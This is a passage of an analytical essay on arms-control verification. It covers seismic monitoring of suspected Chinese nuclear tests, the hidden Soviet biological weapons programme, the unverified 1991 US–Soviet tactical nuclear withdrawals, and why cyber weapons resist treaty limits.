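The United States may know more than it has released. It has aircraft that collect radioactive particles, and it may have intercepted conversations, but Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether it had any evidence beyond the seismic readings. As with missile telemetry, publishing an intercept could show China how to prevent the next one. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban?* cites a Washington Post report of 9 March that U.S. intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. If the agencies do believe this, they presumably have more evidence than a single tremor, but outsiders cannot check.

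If China is innocent, it could do a lot to clear itself by publishing its own seismic recordings. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists must have recordings from much closer stations, in a large national network that is mostly closed to foreigners. Several nearby recordings would fix the location and depth far better than one from Kazakhstan. China's failure to publish them is not strong evidence of guilt, since it is generally secretive about Lop Nur. But Schelling's second standard for an inspection system is whether a truthful state can prove what it says, and the present arrangements do badly on it because data that probably exist have not been released.

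The evidence published so far is too weak to show that China tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020, or to rule out a small decoupled test. The National Academies' figures suggest that a network designed to find much larger explosions would not be able to rule out such a test.

### How much verification is adequate?

A history of the politics of nuclear verification by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher helps explain why better instruments have not ended these arguments. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence limits what a reasonable person can claim, because instruments have known detection limits and every method of evasion has drawbacks. Within that range of reasonable claims, politicians decide how much risk to accept.

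Daley uses decoupling as his example. Opponents of a complete test ban made the most generous assumptions about what a cheating state could do and treated any remaining possibility of undetected cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences for a state caught using it. Both sides made technical arguments, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

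The present figures allow the same argument. An opponent of the treaty can multiply the network's 500-ton threshold by 70 and warn that China could hide a 35-kiloton test, more than twice the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A supporter can reply that, scaling up from Kitov's figure, China would need to make a leak-proof cavity of more than a million cubic metres in salt without satellites detecting the work. The supporter's argument is more convincing. The opponent's case is far stronger for a test of a few hundred tons in a much smaller cavity, but the two sides can then dispute whether such a test would matter enough to reject the treaty. The U.S. Senate voted against ratification by 51 to 48 in 1999, partly because senators doubted that the United States could verify Chinese and Russian compliance.

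Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if the Trump administration insists on testing, governments could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. This would bring the rule closer to what the network can check, as the 150-kiloton treaty did. But it would also legalise tests that might help China improve its warheads. States could still argue about cheating, since a state could decouple a larger explosion to make it appear under the limit.

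The United States has meanwhile tried to improve detection and has talked directly with China. In September 2026, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had been quietly discussing China's arsenal with Beijing amid doubts about China's compliance with the test ban. On 30 September, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to Reuters (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites.

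China and Russia turned down an invitation from the Biden administration to send observers to Nevada, according to SWP. If China now agrees to visits, American experts could learn what the new tunnels at Lop Nur are for and perhaps install instruments to detect future tests. Resolving the dispute about 2020 would be harder, because the radioactive gases that leak from a nuclear test decay within months. The experts would have to find the cavity, if there is one, and drill into it.

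## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a ban without inspection

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons while it was building up the world's largest programme to make them. Other governments learned the full extent of the programme only when scientists who had worked in it defected. A factory that grows anthrax for weapons can look like a vaccine factory from outside, and it gives off no signal comparable to the shaking of the ground in an underground nuclear test.

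### A treaty about purposes

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme. Britain, which had also given up these weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

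The Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Satellites could count the launchers that SALT I limited, but whether a laboratory is violating the Convention often depends on the purpose of its work, and the Convention provides no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

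The United States gave up little by accepting an unverified ban, since it had already renounced biological weapons and thought they had little military use.

### Why Moscow expanded its programme

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), which draws on interviews with former weapons scientists, places the decision to expand the programme between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that the military considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, argued that the new techniques of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. He probably wanted mainly to get money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He supposedly said that the party leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer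 one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had his own reasons for wanting it to grow.

Both men could argue that the Americans had only pretended to stop. The United States had tried to show it was sincere by destroying its stocks in front of journalists and converting its laboratories. But when the Soviet health minister toured a former weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. The usual story was that it had moved to universities and private companies, a claim that touring an empty military laboratory could not disprove.

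In a book summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s had falsely implied to the Soviet Union that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. They call this "a horrendous mistake". The campaign may have strengthened Soviet suspicions, but it does not fully explain the expansion of the Soviet programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended.

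### Hidden in a civilian industry

A secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organisation but reported to the Ministry of Defence. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so new institutes and factories had a believable purpose. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on weapons under civilian cover. Zilinskas lists 15 disease agents that the expanded programme turned into weapons, including smallpox, plague and four livestock diseases.

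The Soviet government classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because the biological weapons were illegal. This secrecy meant that the weapons could not serve as a deterrent. Zilinskas suggests that planners wanted to surprise the United States, perhaps by spreading disease among the survivors of a nuclear war, but the scientists he interviewed were not cleared to know the actual plans.

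The best outside evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. It had killed 3,500 domestic animals in the Soviet Union in 1960, even after a huge vaccination campaign. American intelligence agencies suspected the military plant, but some American scientists thought the Soviet account might be true.

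The dispute lasted until investigators could work in the city. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that livestock had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. The evidence had existed since 1979, but collecting it required access to the city and to the victims' families.

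Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British and American intelligence. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992, 17 years after the Convention came into force.

### Declarations and visits

In 1986 the Convention's members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. They added biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work in 1991. The declarations are not legally binding, and nobody systematically checks them. For most of their history, fewer than half the members submitted one in a typical year, and many declarations were incomplete.

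A rival can compare advance notice of a missile test with the launch, but it usually has nothing to compare with a declaration that a laboratory does defensive research. The declarations the Soviet Union submitted in the late 1980s did not disclose its biological weapons programme.

Site visits were more promising. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment, including chambers for testing explosive devices, that was hard to explain as part of a civilian programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention, and in September Russia promised access to its facilities in a joint statement with the United States and Britain. Teams visited Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian officials made return visits, including to facilities of the American drug company Pfizer.

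The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the process gradually ended. Zilinskas blames the Russian Ministry of Defence, which kept its biological institutes working in secret despite Yeltsin's attempt to end the weapons programme. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and says that all the Soviet work was defensive. The three military institutes remain closed to outsiders, so nobody outside Russia can say with confidence whether weapons work continues there.

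### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the Convention's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them, as well as investigations of suspected violations. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that other governments knew the United States was critical of the draft, but few expected it to reject both the draft and the negotiations, as it did in July 2001. Pearson (2002) records in *Return to Geneva* that a conference to review the Convention adjourned that December for almost a year without agreeing on what to do next.

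American officials said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive if weapons work looks like ordinary biology.

Suppose 5 per cent of a country's biological plants secretly work on weapons, and inspectors visit 20 plants a year, chosen at random. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of recognising a guilty plant when they visit it, they have about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year. If their chance of recognising it is only 10 per cent, the figure falls to about 10 per cent, even though they visit just as many plants. On average, 19 of the 20 plants they visit will be innocent, so if one innocent plant in ten looks suspicious, they will also raise about two false alarms a year.

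The American objections were therefore reasonable, but they did not make rejection inevitable. Britain and Germany had large drug companies with secrets to protect, and both supported the protocol. The Bush administration was also more sceptical of multilateral treaties than most European governments were.

### Where the talks stand in 2026

The members did not return to serious work on verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the talks in Geneva, records that by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text and had five negotiating days left.

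The talks were further from success than that percentage suggests. The group works by consensus, so one state can block the whole report, and agreed paragraphs count only if the whole report passes. On the first day of the August session, delegations reopened several passages they had already accepted informally. The United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures. Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions and had just promised each other closer cooperation on the Convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports a further dispute over whether states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology.

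Even if every state accepted the draft, it would set up only a body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a new working group to discuss verification, with no inspectorate. The last session opened on 7 December with a warning from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that advances in AI and biotechnology are making biological weapons easier to develop, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported. The group is due to report to a conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference warned that if it fails, the whole process "risks imploding".

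### Why missile silos were easier

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of 24 military technologies, offers a general explanation for why some are harder to control than others. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so the study focuses on two more specific features. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. The second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty, which worsens the transparency–security trade-off that kept inspectors out of Saddam's palaces.

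| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Production of nuclear fuel: agreement possible with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: agreement possible with spies, satellites or restricted inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: a "dead zone" for agreement |

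Long-range missiles were not always easy to tell apart from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. American intelligence could now easily tell the two apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides concluded SALT I.

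Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites with this success. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, and that the later change was in the rockets. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can recognise a silo's distinctive features only if it can photograph the silo.

Biotechnology, by contrast, became harder to inspect. The organisms are microscopic, a weapons plant can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant, and a factory can switch quickly from one product to the other. After 1953 molecular biology also spread through medicine, farming and industry, so inspections would have exposed more commercial secrets. Biopreparat could hide weapons work within a large civilian industry, while missile silos have no civilian equivalent.

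### Technology or politics?

The theory's most obvious problem is that the Biological Weapons Convention exists, because the theory predicts that agreements on such technology will fail. Vaynman and Volpe say the Convention supports the theory anyway, because its lack of verification left it badly flawed. This is only partly convincing, since the theory explains well why the Convention has no inspectors but not why states signed it without them. The American decision to give up biological weapons first better explains why they signed.

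Chemical weapons are harder to account for, because the chemical industry is as deeply embedded in the economy as biotechnology and its plants can also make weapons, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an international inspectorate. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology in a category more favourable to arms control because armed forces had few uses for it, but they describe biological weapons as a military niche too. The amounts involved may matter more. A Soviet general quoted by Zilinskas put his country's chemical arsenal at thousands of tons, while a state can keep a small culture of bacteria and grow more when it needs them. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of finding a chemical stockpile.

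Technology explains how the Soviet Union could hide such a large programme, and why the United States could not prove that it had ended its own. Soviet leaders wanted the weapons instead because of rivalry with the United States, a military that tried to copy every American advance, and scientists who needed money. Politics also explains much of what happened after 1992. The military institutes were known sites, and Russia was not keeping them closed to protect a commercial drug industry. Yeltsin admitted the violation, but he could not or would not make his generals open the institutes.

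### Was an unverified ban worth having?

Biological weapons did not become as widespread as many people had feared, and CBW Events argues that the Convention did much to prevent this. It is hard to know how much credit the Convention deserves, because the United States gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty, and other states may have shared its doubts about their usefulness.

The Soviet programme offers some evidence that the ban mattered. The government could not threaten anyone with the weapons, and it told so few of its own officers about them that it might have struggled to use them effectively in a war. When the programme came to light, the United States and Britain could cite Moscow's own promise in demanding access. But the ban did not stop the Soviet Union from building the weapons, and a state that trusted the Convention would have been poorly prepared for an attack.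 The Convention probably discouraged states with a weak interest in biological weapons more than it restrained a superpower that wanted them.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to control behaviour instead of capabilities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already bans the use of biological weapons, and CBW Events reports that some delegates are privately wondering whether it would be a better basis for future work. After a suspected attack, investigators can examine patients and collect samples without inspecting every vaccine plant, although by then people will already be ill. A government can also refuse them access, as the Soviet government did when it kept outside investigators away from the outbreak in Sverdlovsk, one of its own cities, for more than a decade.

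## The 1991 nuclear withdrawals: reassurance without verification

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 but failed to convince Soviet officials that it had done so. In 1991 the two countries made unverified promises about their short-range nuclear weapons, and they kept most of those promises. On 27 September President George H.W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw many of these weapons and destroy whole categories of them. He said it would do this however Moscow reacted, but invited Gorbachev to take similar steps. Eight days later, Gorbachev largely matched Bush's promises. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Yeltsin confirmed Gorbachev's promises on behalf of Russia and added to them.

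These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were political statements, with no treaty, inspections or agreed exchange of data. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, credits them with the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to that time.

### The promises

Short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons include artillery shells, mines, torpedoes and bombs for use on or near a battlefield. The United States had relied on them in Europe to offset the Soviet Union's supposed superiority in conventional forces. The missile treaties did not cover these weapons.

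| Weapons | American promise | Soviet and Russian promise |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all, along with nuclear mines |
| Weapons on surface ships and attack submarines, and for land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw; destroy many and store the rest | Withdraw; destroy a third and store the rest |
| Air defence warheads | None | Move to storage; destroy half |
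| Bombs and missiles for other aircraft | Bombs in Europe not covered | Destroy half; store the rest if the United States did the same |

Both sides could reverse part of what they had promised. Bush's promise about ships applied only in "normal circumstances", so the Navy could return the weapons to sea in a crisis. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been willing to give them all up. The United States did not decide to retire these warheads until 2010.

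### How much the two sides cut

The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The United States had planned to finish the destruction by 1998 but lacked the capacity to dismantle so many warheads in time. Newly independent Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992.

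The total is uncertain because Moscow never said how many weapons it had at the start. Outside estimates for 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. Corin relies on figures from Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton. Handler estimated that between 1991 and 2001 the American stockpile fell from 7,165 weapons to 1,670, and the Russian one from 15,000–21,700 to 3,590. That is a combined cut of 16,900 to 23,600 weapons, so Corin's 17,000 is at the low end. Sokov and Potter put the cut at 25,000 or more, which presumably includes weapons that Russia retired later.

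In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent. As Sokov and Potter point out, the percentage means little without a starting figure. A cut of 75 per cent would leave 3,000 weapons if Russia began with 12,000, but about 5,400 if it began with 21,700. The difference of about 2,400 is larger than Russia's whole tactical stockpile today, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate at 1,794 in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

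Even the American figures can be confusing. Bush's promise covered what was supposedly the entire stock of 850 Lance missile warheads, but government documents show that the United States had dismantled 1,170 Lance warheads by 1997.

### The argument over Russian compliance

The two governments soon disagreed about what "central storage" meant. American officials took it to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons. Russian officials took it to mean any site run by the Defence Ministry department that looks after nuclear warheads, and some of those sites are at naval bases. In 2007 the head of that department, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said Russia no longer had tactical nuclear weapons on its ships but could put them back if necessary, an option Bush had also kept for the United States.

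The more serious dispute was about the ground forces, which were supposed to give up all their nuclear weapons. At a conference in spring 2004, Russia called its work on the promises "almost complete". Six months later it said the promises had been a goodwill gesture and were not binding. The following year the State Department complained that Russia had never publicly accounted for its nuclear artillery shells and mines.

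Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia had finished eliminating the ground forces' warheads. He also reported cuts of 50 per cent in the air force's weapons, 60 per cent in air defence and 30 per cent at sea. If he was right, Russia had met or exceeded Yeltsin's targets except at sea, where the cut fell slightly short of the one-third target. Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely did complete the reductions, two or three years after declaring that it no longer had to.

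The U.S. government did not accept this, and by 2020 it had concluded that Russia was breaking its promise on the ground forces, because those forces had the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It accepted that Russia had moved its warheads to fewer sites and had probably made the overall cuts it declared. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since Russia could have destroyed its old army warheads and still have others for the Iskander.

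Outsiders cannot settle the question by counting missiles. Kristensen and colleagues note that nearly all Russian launchers for tactical nuclear weapons also have a conventional role, so counting launchers would overstate the number of warheads. They have little confidence in their own estimate. In March 2026, U.S. Strategic Command put the number of Russian warheads at "up to 2,000". The United States has about 230, around 100 of them in Europe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*.

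### When a cut is evidence of peaceful intent

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the standard theory of reassurance through costly signals, which are signals that hostile states are much less likely to send. His main result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

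A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the size of the risk matters. Suppose a cut in weapons has an even chance of leading to lasting cooperation, which is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 4 to a hostile one. The expected benefit is then 5 for the peaceful state and 2 for the hostile one. If the cut reduces a state's security by 1 on the same scale, both would make it, so the rival learns nothing. If the loss is 3, only the peaceful state would make the cut. If it is 6, neither would.

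This depends on the hostile state gaining less from the cut than a peaceful state would. If it could use the rival's trust to prepare a successful attack, it might gain more, and a larger cut would not solve the problem.

Real governments are less predictable than this, so a cut shifts the odds without proving anything. If *p* is the chance that the rival is peaceful before it makes the cut, *a* is the chance that a peaceful state would make the cut, and *b* is the chance that a hostile one would, the chance that the rival is peaceful after the cut is

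pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

A state might at first think its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. If a peaceful rival would cut its weapons with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.2, seeing the cut raises the probability that the rival is peaceful to 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If a hostile rival could keep a hidden substitute for the weapons it gives up, it would lose much less by cutting them, so it might do so with probability 0.7. The probability that the rival is peaceful would then rise only to 0.4 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.53.

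| Chance that the rival is peaceful before the cut | After the cut, if hostile states make it with probability 0.2 | After the cut, if hostile states make it with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

When the cut is weak evidence, a government that was already fairly confident remains so, but one that was deeply suspicious has almost no reason to change its mind.

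Imperfect monitoring can recover some of the lost information. Suppose the 0.7 consists of a 0.2 chance that a hostile state cuts honestly and a 0.5 chance that it cuts while hiding a substitute. If the other side has an even chance of finding the substitute, the probability that a hostile state appears to cut honestly falls to 0.45. A cut with no sign of a substitute then raises the chance that the rival is peaceful from 0.5 to 0.64.

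In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, although laboratory players risk far less than governments do. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue that a state can sometimes reassure others without costly acts, just by keeping up a cooperative public line. This is plausible if a hostile state would find it costly to hide its aims for long.

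By Kydd's standard, the 1991 promises were weak evidence of peaceful intent because neither side took much of a risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* noted the day after Bush's speech that one Trident submarine could still destroy the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within half an hour, so even a hostile American government could have given up its artillery shells with little risk. The Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe was far better evidence of Moscow's intentions, since a government planning to attack Western Europe would have been very reluctant to give up those positions.

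### Why both sides mostly kept their word

When hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American intelligence noticed what Corin calls "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces, and Washington was unsure who controlled the nuclear arsenal. Tactical weapons were especially worrying because they seemed the easiest to steal and many were in republics that wanted independence. Soviet leaders had the same fear. Sokov and Potter report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose coalition of opposition groups, had tried to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. The Soviet military had started removing tactical weapons from most of the republics before Bush spoke.

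Gorbachev therefore had good reason to bring the weapons home whatever he thought of the United States. This made his promise more reliable but less informative about his intentions, because a hostile Soviet leader would have been just as afraid of losing the weapons.

The CIA mainly doubted whether Gorbachev could carry out his promises. In *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), it estimated that they covered almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, and it expected Moscow to ask for American help. Congress soon began paying to secure former Soviet weapons. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) describes American, Russian and Kazakh officials working together on this effort. Their cooperation must have given the United States a better view than satellites alone.

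Many of the weapons were also of little military use, which left less reason to cheat on a promise to scrap them. An American Joint Staff study had recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and troublesome, and accurate conventional weapons could do most of the same work.

Some of the withdrawals were at least partly visible. Newly independent governments had committed to sending the weapons back to Russia, and would presumably have noticed if large numbers had stayed. The United States removed its tactical weapons from South Korea and most of those in Europe, where host governments could follow the removals. Nobody outside Russia had a similar view of how it dismantled warheads or decided how many to keep, and most of the later arguments were about those things.

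### Did trust come first?

Sceptics argue that the two countries would have made the same cuts without the speeches. The United States had retired several tactical weapons before Bush spoke. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to scrap were becoming obsolete and would have gone anyway.

The history of the proposals also suggests that trust came before the withdrawals. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush's initiatives took up ideas that Gorbachev had proposed years earlier. The main change in the meantime was in the relationship between the two countries. By September 1991 the Soviet Union had accepted the loss of Eastern Europe and signed START I, and it no longer looked like an immediate threat.

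But the speeches probably made the cuts faster and deeper than they would otherwise have been. The Pentagon's policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, had strongly opposed the plan to scrap nuclear artillery, and Bush overrode them. His public offer also let Gorbachev order large cuts without appearing to make one-sided concessions to the United States. The Soviet Union had less than three months left, so a treaty that took years to negotiate would have come too late to reduce the immediate danger.

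Gorbachev proposed following the promises with talks on a binding treaty that both sides could verify. Sokov and Potter say the United States was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union soon fell apart. Even a simple exchange of starting numbers in 1991 would have made Russia's later percentages much more useful. Russia and NATO exchanged percentages from 1997, but stopped in 1999 after the war in Kosovo.

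Russia seems to have kept reducing its tactical weapons as trust faded, even after it said in 2004 that it was no longer bound by its pledges, and the "significant" increase that U.S. Strategic Command predicted in 2020 has not happened, according to Kristensen and colleagues. This suggests that Russia made the cuts more out of self-interest than to repay American goodwill.

Later attempts to use the same method for long-range weapons had little success. When President George W. Bush proposed deep cuts without a formal agreement in 2001, Vladimir Putin matched the numbers but wanted a treaty, and they settled on a very short one. In 2013 President Obama suggested that the two presidents declare a lower limit of about 1,000 warheads each. Russia refused to consider it without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Relations were much worse than in 1991, and Russia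 was not trying to get rid of its long-range warheads.

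## Cyber weapons: capabilities that cannot be counted or displayed

A cyber weapon is software for disrupting or damaging a rival's computer systems, and it usually works only because of a flaw that the rival has not found. Inspectors who watched a state delete the software could not confirm that it had given up the weapon, because it could have kept a copy. By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, host governments could watch at least some of them leave.

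Cyber weapons are also hard to display, because defenders can patch the flaws they use once those flaws are known. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) gives the example of Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An undisclosed flaw can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it is worth almost nothing once it is public.

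A detailed threat to use a cyber weapon shows the target what to repair, while a vague one sounds like a bluff. A reputation for skill can still deter rivals without a specific threat. Gartzke and Lindsay think the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance probably helped the United States somewhat in deterring rivals, although American officials had wanted to keep both the weapon and the surveillance secret.

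### Why no treaty limits cyber weapons

In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) name four obstacles, one of which is that governments cannot measure each other's cyber strength. Anyone can copy software, and a tool made for one network may do nothing to another, so the number of tools would be a poor measure of a state's strength. The skill of its hackers would be a better one, but a treaty could hardly limit skill, and many skilled hackers do not work for governments.

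The effects of new techniques are also hard to predict. Nuclear weapons took a long time to develop, often visibly, which gave negotiators time to adjust. New cyber techniques can appear with almost no warning, so a treaty might be out of date before states sign it.

Compliance would also be hard to monitor. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and they would learn how to attack those networks in the process. Without inspectors, a rival would have to break into the networks to monitor them, whereas a satellite can take pictures from outside. A government that discovers the break-in may be unable to tell whether the rival is checking compliance, collecting other intelligence or preparing an attack.

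The last obstacle is enforcement. A victim has to identify the attacker with enough confidence to convince the treaty's other members, perhaps long after the event. It then has to choose a proportionate punishment for damage that may be entirely virtual.

Monitoring seems the most serious of the four. The United States and the Soviet Union also argued about violations of SALT II, but still broadly observed its limits. Governments could avoid counting tools by banning attacks on certain targets, such as power grids. But a state could secretly prepare such an attack while appearing to comply, and no government would accept the inspections that might reveal this. This is an extreme form of the transparency–security trade-off, and it helps explain why Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the same "dead zone" for agreement as biotechnology.

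### Secret access to nuclear command

Gartzke and Lindsay are sceptical about most warnings of cyberwar. They think cyber operations usually make strong states slightly stronger and let weak states harass strong ones. They make an exception for attacks on a state's nuclear command system, which consists of the sensors that warn of an attack, the posts from which leaders give orders, the forces that carry out those orders, and the communications network that links all of these. Interfering with this system might prevent a launch without destroying any missiles.

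Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable, they argue, because each side can show the other what it has. A state loses little by displaying a missile, since its rival has no reliable defence against it. Both sides then know that a war would be disastrous and have good reason to compromise. If one side secretly gains access to the other's command system, the two sides no longer share this understanding. The attacker knows it has an advantage but cannot prove it without prompting the target to repair the flaw, and the target still believes its missiles will work.

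Suppose two states are in a crisis, and each values winning at 10, backing down at −10 and nuclear war at −100. If neither backs down, they fight a nuclear war. The target will stand firm if it thinks its rival is more than about 82 per cent likely to back down. It might reasonably put that chance at 90 per cent, because it thinks a war would be as disastrous for the rival as for itself.

But the rival has secretly acquired a 95 per cent chance of preventing retaliation. If it would lose nothing in a war without retaliation, its expected loss from war is 5, less than the 10 it would lose by backing down. So it also stands firm, and they fight. If the target had known this, it would have backed down and lost 10 instead of 100.

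The outcome changes if the target notices something. The target may also be mistaken, because of a false alarm or deception by the rival. The table adapts Gartzke and Lindsay's summary of the possibilities.

| What the target believes | Nobody has compromised its command system | A rival has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no breach | Deterrence holds | War is more likely because the target overrates its forces |
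| There is a breach it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire while it thinks it still can | The rival can demand concessions, or the target may fire while it thinks it still can |
| There was a breach, now repaired | Suspicion and hostility grow | Suspicion and hostility grow |

Most earlier writers worried that a government that discovered a breach might use its weapons before it lost them. Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected breach more dangerous, because a government that discovers a breach learns it is weaker than it thought and may decide to compromise.

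They think the risk is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state has the skill to hack into the weak state's weapons systems, and can hope to disable a small arsenal completely. The weak state may risk war because it trusts weapons that will not work. Its allies may take risks too, if they rely on the same weapons for protection.

Wargames offer some support for this account of the attacker. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a study with 580 players, found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their own cyber access and planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. The first finding may not hold in a real crisis, where leaders have cities to lose.

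The theory's weakest assumption is that the attacker knows its access will work. Lindsay (2019) later wrote that the difficulty of getting into these systems remotely and controlling them covertly "cannot be overstated". An attacker cannot fully rehearse on the real system, so it may overrate its advantage. If the true chance of preventing retaliation in the example is 50 per cent instead of 95, the attacker's expected loss from war is 50. It should then have backed down, and both sides would be entering the war by mistake.

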